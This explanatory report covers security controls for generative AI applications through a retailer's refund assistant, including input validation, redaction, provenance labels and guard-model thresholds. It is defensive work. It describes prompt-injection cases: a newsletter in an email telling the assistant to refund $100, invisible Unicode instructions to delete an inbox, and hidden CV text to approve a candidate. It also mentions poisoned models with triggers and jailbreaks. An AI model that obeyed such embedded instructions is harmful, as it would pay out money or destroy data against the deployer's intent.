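# Continuous security controls for generative AI applications: input validation, output verification, behaviour tracking and their documentation

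## What a generative AI application is and where its controls sit

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or code in response to an input. Most business uses of it rest on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An organisation such as a bank or a shop typically rents access to a model from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or downloads one, and then builds an application around it. The application is the whole deployed system: the model, its instructions, the documents it retrieves, its tools and the surrounding software. The company that supplies the model is the provider, and the organisation that runs the application is the deployer.

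A deployer usually has little control over how the model works, so most of its security effort goes into what surrounds the model. It can check inputs and outputs, and it can keep measuring how the application behaves after release. For an auditor to rely on these controls, the deployer also has to document them in a form that someone else can test.

### One request, step by step

This report's running example is an invented retailer whose customer-support assistant handles 100,000 requests a day. The assistant reads the company's help pages and customers' emails, and it can refund up to $100 without staff approval. The figures are round to keep the arithmetic easy.

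Suppose a customer writes that a $34 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. Before calling the model, the retailer's software assembles a context, all the text the model will receive for this request. The context begins with the system prompt, the instructions the retailer wrote in advance (be polite, discuss only orders and products, follow the returns policy). The software then adds descriptions of the available tools, followed by the earlier turns of the conversation. Next, it searches the help pages for passages close in meaning to the customer's message and adds the best matches, here probably the page on damaged goods. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The search turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings have embeddings that lie near each other. If the customer emailed about the kettle last week, the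 software adds that email too.

The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens and continues it. The continuation might be a reply, but here it is more likely to be a tool call, a structured request for software to do something. The model produces a call to look up the order. Ordinary code runs the lookup and adds the order record to the context. The model then produces a second call, to refund $34, and other code makes the payment using the retailer's credentials. The model writes its reply only after that result comes back, and the software sends the reply to the customer.

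In this simple case, one short complaint led to three passes through the model and two actions in other systems. Eilon Cohen, head of security research at Pillar Security, told the software-security company ReversingLabs that one user request can set off dozens or hundreds of operations behind the scenes.

### Where the controls attach

A security control is a safeguard whose stated purpose is to prevent, detect or correct a security failure. A preventive control stops the failure from happening, as when the refund code rejects any amount above $100. A detective control reveals a failure that has happened or is under way, such as an alert that goes off when refunds this hour are running at five times their usual level. A corrective control limits or repairs the damage, such as a switch that suspends the refund tool while staff investigate. The same technology can be more than one type of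 control, depending on how it is used. A classifier is preventive if it blocks a suspicious email before the model receives it, but detective if it only logs a score for someone to read later.

Generative AI applications need three controls in particular. Input validation checks everything that enters the model's context. Output verification checks what the model produces before a person or another system relies on it. Behaviour tracking repeatedly measures a deployed application to detect changes in how it responds.

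| Point in the kettle request | What passes that point | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Customer sends the message | The complaint | Input validation |
| Software fills the context | Help pages, last week's email | Input validation |
| Model produces a tool call | Order lookup, refund of $34 | Output verification, before the code runs |
| Tool returns a result | Order record, payment confirmation | Input validation |
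| Model writes the reply | Text for the customer | Output verification, before sending |
| Afterwards, across many requests | Records of inputs, actions and replies | Behaviour tracking |

Input validation appears three times in the table. A deployer that checks only the customer's message leaves the help pages, emails and tool results unchecked, although the model receives them in the same way. Unlike the other controls, behaviour tracking does not sit on the path of any single request. It can show that the assistant has been giving more generous refunds since Tuesday, which no check on one request could show, but only after the retailer has paid them.

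### Why a one-time assessment ages

Thorough testing, fixes and sign-off before launch are a reasonable start for conventional software, but they may not be enough for the assistant. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, explained to ReversingLabs that traditional software has fixed behaviour that people can review and approve, whereas an agent generates its behaviour afresh on every run. An agent is an application in which the model chooses and carries out steps itself.

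Answers to the same question can vary because the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software normally draws from those probabilities instead of always taking the most likely token. This limits what a test can establish. Suppose testers send 300 requests drawn at random from real traffic and none fails. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, which for this retailer would mean 1,000 failures a day. That bound applies only to ordinary traffic, and an attacker will deliberately choose an unusual request.

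Providers update their models, sometimes without changing the product name, and retire old versions. If a provider offers a fixed, dated version, the deployer can keep using it, but usually not indefinitely. An update that improves the model on average may still change how it handles a refund rule that matters to this retailer.

The deployer also changes the application, probably more often than the provider does. Someone may edit the returns page or rewrite the system prompt to make the assistant sound friendlier. If an engineer adds a tool that changes delivery addresses, an assessment that put the worst case at a wrongful $100 refund is out of date, because the assistant can now redirect a parcel worth far more.

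Respan (2026), a company that sells testing tools for AI agents, points out that a poisoned model can pass routine tests because it behaves normally until a specific trigger appears. Hostile text in a document store or an assistant's long-term memory is a related problem, since it affects every later session that draws on that store or memory.

Maccherone concludes from this that security teams should stop adding gates in front of agents and put their effort into feedback, which means sensing a failure quickly, finding its cause and adapting. The argument for feedback is strong, and monitoring deployed AI is hard enough that NIST, the US standards agency, has devoted a report to it. The argument against gates is much weaker, because a gate can refuse a $5,000 refund without predicting what the model will do.

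### Prompt injection

Prompt injection, the attack that most shapes these controls, uses text in an input to make the model act against the deployer's intent. The text may come from the user or from something the application retrieves. In the retailer's case, an email about a late parcel might also contain an instruction to the assistant to approve a refund. The model may act on that instruction, although human customer-service staff would have dismissed it.

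The reason is that everything in the context, from the deployer's own instructions to a retrieved page or a tool result, reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens. As Respan explains, nothing enforces a boundary between the trusted and untrusted parts. Web developers met a similar problem decades ago in SQL injection, where an attacker typed database commands into an ordinary form field. They largely solved it with the parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent. Developers can mark the untrusted parts and train the model to disregard instructions there, which helps but doesn't guarantee that the model will always do so.

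Steve Wilson, who founded the best-known list of LLM security risks, told ReversingLabs that three years ago prompt injection had looked comparable to SQL injection, which developers can largely avoid with enough care. He now regards it as unavoidable. In the same article, Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo said that every mitigation lowers the probability, but not to zero. Mathematical proofs that rely on cryptographic assumptions support a similar conclusion about filters.

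### The OWASP Top 10 for 2026

Wilson's list comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes free security guidance. Its documents have no legal force, but auditors and corporate buyers often treat them as a baseline. OWASP (2026) released the current edition, the Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026, at the start of August, with contributions from hundreds of security specialists. An SC Media article produced in partnership with the project gives the ten in order. They appear here with their positions in the 2025 edition.

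| 2026 | Risk | 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Input that changes the model's behaviour against the developer's intent |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Confidential data reaching an unauthorised channel, including logs and tool calls |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | More functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Compromised third-party models, data or components |
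| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Tampering with training data or with material the application retrieves |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Uncontrolled use that runs up cost or exhausts capacity |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Credible but wrong output that a person or program acts on |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Extraction of system prompts, tool descriptions and other hidden instructions |
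| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Faults in similarity search, such as a leak between customers' documents |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Other software using model output without checking it |

Earlier editions ranked the risks only by a vote of practitioners. For 2026 the project also gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. It built classifiers to read the records, and 6,639 had enough detail to sort. The vote made up three quarters of the final weight and the incidents one quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders chose this split because the list is a consensus product that one noisy year of data should not overturn, but a quarter is enough to move an entry by a tier where practitioners' views and the incident data differ widely.

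The practitioner vote and the incident count differ most on two risks, one of which is prompt injection. Practitioners ranked it first, but by raw incident count it would not have made the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database and the count understates the risk.

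That may well be right, but the count isn't enough to confirm it. The number would be just as low if attackers rarely tried injection, or if investigators recorded injections under their consequences, such as data leaks. Public vulnerability databases also mostly record flaws in products that many organisations share, so an attack on one retailer's private assistant might never appear there. The better argument for ranking injection first is that the weakness exists wherever a model reads text from outside and can lead to several of the other nine.

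Misinformation is the opposite case. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from a company that sells application-security testing, notes that voters ranked it near the bottom, while it ranked near the top in the incident record. It finished seventh because the vote carried more weight. The retailer's assistant might, for example, confidently tell customers they have 60 days to return a kettle when the policy allows 30. Such an error needs no attacker, so screening for malicious input will not catch it.

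The vote and the record agreed on excessive agency, which made one of the two largest climbs on the list. Improper output handling fell furthest, though its scope grew. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer, warned in the ReversingLabs article against taking that fall as a sign of safety, since the entry dropped only because others had become more urgent.

*OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a practitioner's reading in Chinese, regroups the ten risks in a way that gives deployers a better idea of where to put controls than the ranking does. Six of the risks (numbers 1, 2, 3, 8, 9 and 10) have their main defences on the path of a request. Supply chain and poisoning belong to the lifecycle of models and data, where checks on origin matter more than checks on any one message. Unbounded consumption and misinformation threaten budgets and people's trust. The grouping is Eric's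 own, but it shows that a retailer could check every request carefully and still install a compromised model.

Respan advises recording the list's edition with each audit finding, because the numbering has changed. "LLM06" meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition and now means unbounded consumption. The list treats the model mainly as a component inside an application. In December 2025, OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, for models that act through tools and carry memory between sessions. Both lists apply to the retailer's assistant, which mostly answers questions but can also pay out money.

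OWASP's main advice is to assume that someone will fool the model and to build the rest of the system so that nothing important breaks. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...* (Constantin, 2026) lists Wilson's practical recommendations: read-only tools where possible, requests that run with only the user's access rights, policy enforcement between the model and other systems, and human approval for anything hard to reverse. Constantin also notes that Wilson is an executive at Exabeam, a security company, and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The advice is still sound, and most of it predates generative AI.

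For the retailer, the $100 limit therefore belongs in the refund code, because a hostile email could persuade the model to ignore a limit that is only in the system prompt. The code should also confirm that the order belongs to the customer who is asking. With both checks in place, an attacker whose injection succeeds can get at most $100, and only on their own order. The retailer can tolerate one such loss, but if one request in a thousand succeeded, it would lose up to $10,000 a day in refunds that were all within the limit.

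## Validating inputs with fixed rules

A limit in the refund code caps the loss from a successful injection. Input validation comes earlier and reduces how often hostile, oversized or needlessly personal material reaches the model. Control catalogues give little detail on how to do it. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* gives it one line, on filtering harmful or sensitive inputs, and NIST's matching control, SI-10, is about as general. In practice, that line covers half a dozen separate checks, most of which are fixed rules. A fixed rule always produces the same decision for the same input, so an auditor can reproduce its results.

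Web developers have validated inputs with fixed rules for decades. MDN's guide *Input validation* distinguishes syntactic checks, which test a value's form, from semantic checks, which test whether the value makes sense. It also recommends allowlists (accept only what is on the list) over denylists, because an allowlist rejects anything its author did not foresee. A quantity field that accepts only whole numbers from 1 to 10 needs little other validation. But nobody can write an allowlist for the text of a customer's email, since almost any sentence might belong to a legitimate complaint.

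### Why the SQL remedy does not carry over

Free text causes trouble in ordinary software too. MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses, warns that validation is not always enough to make such text safe, and gives the surname O'Brien as an example. A check on names should accept it as valid, but in SQL an apostrophe marks the end of a piece of text. If a program pastes the name straight into a query, the database takes "O" as the name and tries to interpret "Brien" as part of the command.

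The parameterised query solves this without checking the name, because the database parses the command first, with an empty slot for the surname. This works only because SQL's grammar separates commands from data.

A prompt has no grammar that separates instructions from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, David C explains that a model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Suppose a recruiter's software asks a model to score a CV that contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. The software has no way to make the model treat the CV only as data. Two years earlier, the NCSC had suggested that prompt injection might become the SQL injection of the future, according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC*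 (2025). The 2025 NCSC article warns that it may be worse.

David C proposes a different comparison, with the "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so they can only make such tricks less likely and less damaging. One of the article's rules, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. For example, while the retailer's assistant reads a customer's email, it should be able to do only what that customer could do when logged in to the website.

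The article also warns against blocking known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Fixed rules are therefore a poor way to decide whether a sentence is an attack, and deployers usually use classifiers for that. Fixed rules work much better for questions with definite answers, such as who sent a message, how long it is and what type of file is attached.

### One email, from sender to structured fields

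Suppose a customer, Helen Marsh, emails the retailer to say that the $34 kettle in order 48213 arrived cracked. She gives her phone number, mentions that her neighbour Tom Bexley took the parcel in, attaches a photo and signs off with a Scottish flag emoji. A forwarded newsletter from a voucher site appears below her message and contains an instruction for any AI assistant that reads it to refund the full $100.

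The retailer's mail server first verifies the digital signature that Helen's email provider added, and the software then matches her address to a customer account. If the signature fails, the assistant can still explain the returns policy, but the software will not load any order. The account also lets the retailer limit how many messages each customer can send, perhaps to ten an hour, with a second cap on all customers together. The software delays or refuses any message above either limit and logs the event.

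Rate limits mainly slow down experimentation. In an example from OWASP's *Input threats*, an attack that needs 10,000 attempts takes about seven days at one attempt a minute, which leaves time to notice it. According to the same guide, a limit has no effect on an injection that works the first time, and attackers can spread their attempts over many accounts. Authentication also has a gap, because it can confirm that Helen sent the email but doesn't check the newsletter included in it.

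The software next checks the input's size, counting bytes and then tokens, because the context holds a limited number of tokens and providers usually charge by the token. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* recommends size limits, user quotas and timeouts, partly to prevent "denial of wallet", in which an attacker runs up the deployer's bill. An email can cost more than its length suggests because each pass through the model sends the whole context again. The kettle request took three passes, so a forwarded thread of 10,000 tokens would add 30,000 input tokens to the request's total.

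A sensible budget reserves separate space for the email and the help pages, so that a long email cannot crowd out the returns policy. If an email exceeds its share, asking for a shorter one is safer than cutting it silently, since the lost part might contain the order number or say that the customer no longer wants a refund. Helen's email is well within the limit, but nearly every injection is too, because a hostile instruction can fit in one sentence.

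The software then checks the photo and the HTML body. It compares the photo's opening bytes with its declared type, because a file named kettle.jpg may not be an image. HTML needs a parsing library because, as OWASP's 2018 guide *C5* explains, it is too complex for regular expressions (patterns for matching text). The retailer can configure the parser to keep the text a person would see and discard scripts, comments and text styled to be invisible.

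Word files and spreadsheets are compressed XML. *Input Validation*, a security standard from the consultancy Secodis, limits the size of XML documents and how deeply their elements may nest. It also disables external entities, which are references that make a parser fetch other files. OWASP's *Validate All Inputs* advises using a temporary container with few privileges to run code that rebuilds objects from untrusted data. The same precaution suits attachments because parsers have security flaws of their own. When a file fails validation, the software sets it aside, logs the failure and asks the customer to resend it. A valid photo can still contain written instructions, which a model that accepts images may follow.

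Character normalisation reduces the number of ways that Unicode, the standard that numbers every character, can encode what looks like the same word. The software uses a standard conversion called NFKC to replace variants such as full-width letters with ordinary ones, and it also removes invisible characters. For matching against lists, OWASP adds case conversion that does not depend on the server's language settings and a mapping of look-alike letters from different alphabets to one form. This mapping should apply only to the copy used for matching, because otherwise a Greek or Russian email would reach the model garbled.

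AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* describes an email that looks harmless on screen but contains an instruction, written in invisible characters, to delete the whole inbox. AWS supplies code that strips the relevant block of characters and lets the rest through, so an input that fails this check is normally cleaned and logged rather than refused. A small side effect is that Helen's flag reaches the model as a plain black one, because the flags of England, Scotland and Wales depend on those characters. Stripping every invisible character would do more harm, because Persian and several Indian scripts need some of them for correct spelling. The newsletter's sentence is written in ordinary visible letters, so it comes through unchanged.

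The software can now extract the order number, check that it has five digits and look it up. The order system returns a record in JSON, a text format made of named fields. A schema specifies which fields the record must have and what each may contain. For example, the total must be a non-negative number and the status must be one of four words. If the record does not match the schema, the software withholds it from the model and retries or passes the case to staff. Semantic checks then test whether the order belongs to Helen's account and falls within the returns period. A schema offers little protection for a field such as "delivery note", where any text is valid.

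The Model Context Protocol (2025), an open standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool publish a schema for its results. The tool's server must return results that fit the schema, but the protocol only recommends that the client, the software on the deployer's side, check them. The November 2025 revision also recommends that clients validate tool results before passing them to the model. A deployer therefore has to confirm that its own client performs these checks. The July 2026 revision lets a server list only the tools that a request's credentials permit, which is one practical way to apply the NCSC article's rule about privileges.

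### Redacting personal data and secrets

The assistant can settle the complaint without Helen's phone number or her neighbour's name. If these details stay in the prompt, copies end up with the model provider and in the retailer's logs and traces. Redacting them before calling the model protects all of these places, but stored logs still need a separate check for anything the redaction missed.

*Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a redactor with three parts. Regular expressions find items with a regular shape, such as phone numbers and email addresses. A known-entity rule searches for the name of the person whose record the software is already handling, here Helen. A small model trained for named-entity recognition looks for other people's names, such as Tom's. This last part is statistical, but the software applies a fixed rule after each detection.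 It replaces each distinct value with a numbered placeholder such as PERSON_1 and can restore the original afterwards. The numbers help the generative model tell people apart, but a full name and a first name alone get different numbers, so "Helen Marsh" and "Helen" would look like two people.

The team tested the design on 100 synthetic CVs containing 900 items of personal data. Regular expressions and the known-entity rule together caught 88.9%, missing only the 100 referees' names. With the name-finding model added, the redactor caught everything. The fastest version took about 13 milliseconds, compared with roughly nine seconds for a typical call to the language model, so speed is a poor reason to leave out the name-finding model. The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because the CVs were short and shared one layout, and the 100 referees had only five different names.

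Results on harder text are far worse. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. One was Presidio, a Microsoft tool that combines regular expressions with name recognition and that *SurrogateShield* (2026) describes as current practice in large organisations. Presidio detected 7% of high-sensitivity items, which include health data, criminal offences and dates of birth, while two general-purpose language models detected about three quarters. Part of that gap is probably due to missing coverage rather than failed recognition. Yashwant and colleagues had to write their own patterns for US street addresses, ZIP codes and dates of birth because Presidio had none in the form they needed. A deployer using its default settings can expect similar missing patterns.

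Privacy Filter is a small model that OpenAI released in 2026 and that deployers can run on their own machines. OpenAI reports a detection rate of 98% and a precision of 94%, meaning that 94% of what the model flagged was personal data. On legal and medical text, *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) reports a detection rate of 64% to 67% for the same model and a precision of only 25% to 27%. That paper introduces a competing model, and it counts a detection as correct only if its boundaries match exactly. In tests by Vats and colleagues, Privacy Filter's combined score for precision and detection was 0.51 when any overlap counted and 0.17 when boundaries had to match. Some of the apparent false alarms are therefore real names marked with a word too many or too few.

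| Test | Text | Detector | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yashwant and colleagues | Short synthetic CVs | Regular expressions and known name | 88.9% |
| Yashwant and colleagues | Short synthetic CVs | The same, plus name-finding model | 100% |
| Vats and colleagues | High-sensitivity items, 25 languages | Presidio | 7% |
| Vats and colleagues | High-sensitivity items, 25 languages | Privacy Filter | 57% |
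| Vats and colleagues | High-sensitivity items, 25 languages | GPT-4.1 | 74% |
| Vats and colleagues | High-sensitivity items, 25 languages | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% |
| *GLiNER2-PII* | Legal and medical | GLiNER2-PII | 72% and 68% |
| *GLiNER2-PII* | Legal and medical | Privacy Filter | 64% to 67% |
| OpenAI | Public benchmark | Privacy Filter | 98% |

With a spread this wide, the retailer has to measure the detection rate on a hand-labelled sample of its own emails. If 20,000 of its daily requests name a third party and the detector finds 90% of the names, 2,000 names a day still reach the provider.

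The retailer should also count what the redactor removes by mistake. In OpenAI's example email, the filter masks a product's launch date and a project file number along with the names. If it also masked order number 48213, the assistant could not find the order, so the retailer has good reason to extract the order number before redacting. Yashwant and colleagues kept a short list of exceptions so that their software would not treat the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person's name.

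Passwords and access keys also need to be replaced with placeholders, and Privacy Filter has a category for them. A placeholder keeps a password from the model, but the customer has already emailed it, so the retailer should also tell the customer to change it.

The detectors that score best on sensitive data pose a privacy problem, because sending an email to a remote language model for redaction discloses the data the retailer wants to protect. *SurrogateShield* raises this objection to Amazon's and Google's cloud detection services. Running a model on the retailer's own machines avoids this disclosure. If that model fails to load, Yashwant and colleagues advise falling back to regular expressions, which let some names through, rather than skipping redaction and exposing everything.

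### Labelling content by source

The newsletter's sentence is still in the email after all these checks, because it came from a verified sender in a short, well-formed message and contains no personal data. The same could happen with a help page or a tool result. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) lists web pages, emails, tickets, knowledge-base entries and text returned by tools among the sources an attacker may control, so they need the same checks on size, format, characters and personal data as the customer's own message. OWASP recommends running those checks as early as possible, which for a help page means when it enters the search index.

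Software can also record where each piece of text came from. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI advice in industrial plants, bases trust on provenance rather than wording. Even if an email claims to be from the finance department, the software that fetched it assigns the label. *MemLineage* (2026) uses three trust levels: trusted for the user's own prompts, semi-trusted for results from audited tools, and external for web pages and outside documents. Labels also pass to derived text, because otherwise the model's summary of a hostile email could look like the company's own material.

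A label can go into the prompt as markers around the untrusted text, though OWASP calls this only a partial mitigation. *Origin Is All You Need* explores building labels into the model, but this requires changes to the architecture and weights that a retailer renting a model cannot make. Labels are more dependable when ordinary code keeps them outside the prompt, where text given to the model cannot alter them.

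*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) builds a defence on labels of this kind. Its software establishes origin from authenticated senders and protected database fields, and ignores any identity claimed in the text. Before a sensitive tool runs, ordinary code checks that each protected value, such as a payment recipient, appears in a source the task allows. On a benchmark of agent tasks using GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 49.6% of the time without the defence and 0.3% with it. With no attack under way, the defence reduced the share of tasks completed from 46.7% to 36.7%. It assumes that sender authentication works, and it does not cover harm done through the wording of a reply.

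Text of uncertain origin should be labelled untrusted, because a missed label does more harm than an unnecessary one. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer screen, points out that a missed label lets an attacker's text reach the privileged model, whereas an over-cautious label only hides something useful, such as a button.

The whole body of Helen's email must be treated as untrusted, since software cannot reliably separate her words from the newsletter. The $34 total comes from a protected field in the order system, but the $100 appears only in the email, so the refund code can refuse it without checking whether the sentence was an attack.

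## Detecting malicious inputs with guard models

The refund code can reject the newsletter's $100 request, but the sentence containing that request could still distort the assistant's reply or trigger a tool call that no rule covers. Many deployers therefore add a guard model, a classifier or language model that scores text against a policy. Unlike a fixed rule, it can recognise an instruction that nobody listed in advance. But it also misses some attacks and flags some ordinary emails. Nearly all of the retailer's email is ordinary, so even a low false-positive rate produces many wrong flags.

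### From text to a score

Most guards for prompt injection are small classifiers. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen of them, and all but one had fewer than 600 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with billions in general-purpose language models. A developer trains such a classifier on examples labelled as attacks or as ordinary text. For each new input, the classifier produces one number per label, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of the attack label is the score. The policy on what counts as an attack is defined only by the training examples, so changing it requires retraining the classifier.

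The alternative is to give a general-purpose model a written policy and a question. Liu tried this too, showing a model the user's request and one tool result and asking whether the result tried to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. The software reads the probabilities that the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as its next token and calculates:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

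If "Yes" has probability 0.54 and "No" has 0.06, the score is 0.9. Some providers hide these probabilities. The software can then ask the model to rate its own confidence from 1 to 10, which gives a coarser score.

Staff can edit a written policy in minutes, but small changes to the prompt can affect what the model flags. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, had models answer A for "flag" and B for "do not flag", and then swapped the letters. In four of twelve combinations of model and test set, the swap changed the model's main fault from flagging too much to flagging too little, or the reverse. Rewording the policy did this only once. The whole prompt, including the answer letters, is therefore part of the control, and any edit to it calls for a new test.

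With either type of guard, the retailer's software compares the score with a threshold. If the score is higher, the software can block the email, remove the suspicious passage or hand the case to staff.

Many small classifiers accept only 512 tokens at a time, so the software splits longer text into windows and uses the highest score. This raises the false positive rate. If each window has probability p of a false positive and there are N windows, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A forwarded thread of 10,000 tokens makes 20 windows, so a 1% rate per window becomes 18% for the thread. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives a more extreme example, where 402 windows turn 1% into 98%. The real rates are probably lower, because the formula assumes that windows are independent and windows from the same document are not. To keep the thread's rate at 1% by this formula,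 the retailer would need a threshold strict enough to lower the rate per window to about 0.05%.

### Choosing the threshold

Many guards come with a default threshold of 0.5, which has no special meaning for the retailer. A better method, used in *Confidently Wrong* (2026), is to run the guard on harmless text and set the threshold so that only 1% of the scores exceed it. The retailer could score 10,000 ordinary emails and place the threshold just below the hundredth-highest score. For a false positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold would depend on only the ten highest-scoring emails, so the retailer would want a larger sample. Someone should also read the top-scoring emails, since an unnoticed attack among them would push the threshold too high.

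Setting a guard model's threshold to allow fewer false positives also makes it catch fewer attacks, sometimes far fewer. In *PromptShield* (2025), the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard detected 22.8% of attacks at its default threshold, with about 3% false positives. Tightening the threshold to allow at most 1% false positives cut detection to 12.8%. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) therefore separates ranking ability from decision quality, since a guard that usually ranks attacks above harmless text may still make poor decisions at any threshold the deployer can accept.

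Moving the threshold cannot fix every mistake. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a classifier that scored above 0.98 on a combined measure of precision and detection, but it flagged 31% of 872 harmless prompts that mentioned security, instructions or similar subjects, all taken from public collections. On a larger set that included these prompts, 32% scored at least 0.9 and 63% scored 0.1 or less, so raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would have cleared hardly any of the wrongly flagged prompts. The simplest of their three classifiers treated words such as "disregard" and "instructions" as strong signs of an attack, so a customer who writes "please disregard my previous instructions and deliver to my office" could easily set off a guard like that.

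A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance of an attack. Hu tested six general-purpose models on harmful content and found all of them overconfident. Temperature scaling adjusts the scores by dividing their log-odds by a constant fitted to labelled examples. For the most overconfident model the constant was 9, which turns a score of 0.99 into about 0.62. The correction reduced the error in stated confidence by a factor of 2.8 to 6 but left the order of the scores unchanged, so a threshold that flags the same top 1% makes the same mistakes as before.

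Even a corrected score depends on how common attacks were in the data used to correct it. About half the items in Hu's test sets were harmful, so a well-calibrated score of 0.9 there means that an item is nine times as likely to be harmful as harmless. If only one request in 1,000 is an attack, the same score corresponds to a probability of about 0.9% that the request is an attack.

### How many alarms are real

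The same arithmetic applies to the whole stream of alarms. Let π be the share of requests that are attacks, D the detection rate and F the false positive rate. The guard's precision, the share of its alarms that are real, is:

πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Suppose 100 of the retailer's 100,000 daily requests are attacks, and the guard detects 90% of attacks but also flags 1% of legitimate requests. It catches 90 attacks and raises 999 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alarms are real. If checking an alarm takes three minutes, the false ones take about 50 hours of staff time a day.

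| Attacks a day | Detection rate | False positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 100 | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 10 | 90% | 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |

Shire and Kim calculated that 89% of their own classifier's alarms were real when one in every ten inputs was an attack, but only 7% were real when one in 1,000 was. If a vendor reports precision on a test set where half the items are attacks, that figure will therefore be higher than the precision the retailer sees in practice.

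The retailer also checks more than one text per request. The kettle complaint involved five, from the email to the payment confirmation. If the guard scores each text separately with a 1% false positive rate, and the errors are independent, 4.9% of harmless requests, or about 4,900 a day, trigger at least one false alarm.

Whether a threshold is worthwhile depends on the costs of false alarms and missed attacks. Hu uses the formula R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss, where FA is the false positive rate, Miss is the share of attacks missed and λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. Suppose a false alarm costs the retailer $5 and a missed attack costs the full $100, so λ is 20. With no guard, 100 attacks cost $10,000 a day. A guard with 90% detection and 1% false positives cuts this to about $6,000, mostly from false alarms. A stricter threshold with 60% detection and 0.1% false positives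 would cut the total to about $4,500, even though four times as many attacks would get through. But if a false alarm cost only $1, the looser threshold would be cheaper, at about $2,000 against $4,100.

### Small classifiers against general-purpose models

*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) found that asking a leading general-purpose model whether a prompt was harmful beat every specialised guard in the comparison. Its successor, *BELLS-O* (2026), had more mixed results. In that study, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, none of whom works for a guard vendor, compared 33 systems from 17 developers on requests for harmful material, jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model drop its own safety rules) and prompt injection. The table shows the systems with the highest detection rates on each, with costs scaled to checking each of the retailer's daily requests once.

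| Task | Guard | Type | Detection | False positives | Delay | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Qwen3Guard 8B | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s | $12.90 |
| Harmful requests | gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 s | $6.40 |
| Harmful requests | Ministral 3B | General | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 s | $2.90 |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 s | Free tier |
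| Prompt injection | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.6% | 14.4% | 0.21 s | Free tier |
| Prompt injection | PIGuard | Specialised | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 s | $1.90 |

The best specialised guards and the best general-purpose models detect harmful requests about equally well, but specialised guards are typically about five times faster. General-purpose models do better on jailbreaks, largely because specialised guards flag harmless requests written in the style of an attack. The median false positive rate in the jailbreak tests was 50.4% for specialised guards and 14.2% for general-purpose models. No general-purpose model detected more than 69.2% of prompt injections, but the comparison puts these models at a disadvantage because their prompt asked about harm and did not mention injection.

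Liu asked two general-purpose models directly about injection. At a 1% false positive rate, the models detected between 54% and 78% of attacks on simulated agents, fewer than the best small classifiers did. Both models date from 2024 and have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so a current large model might well do better.

Specialised guards vary widely in what they cover. Hu tested four of them on the same items as the general-purpose models. All four had false-alarm rates below the general-purpose models' average of 33%, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm. A deployer should therefore compare a guard's documented policy with its own before looking at any score.

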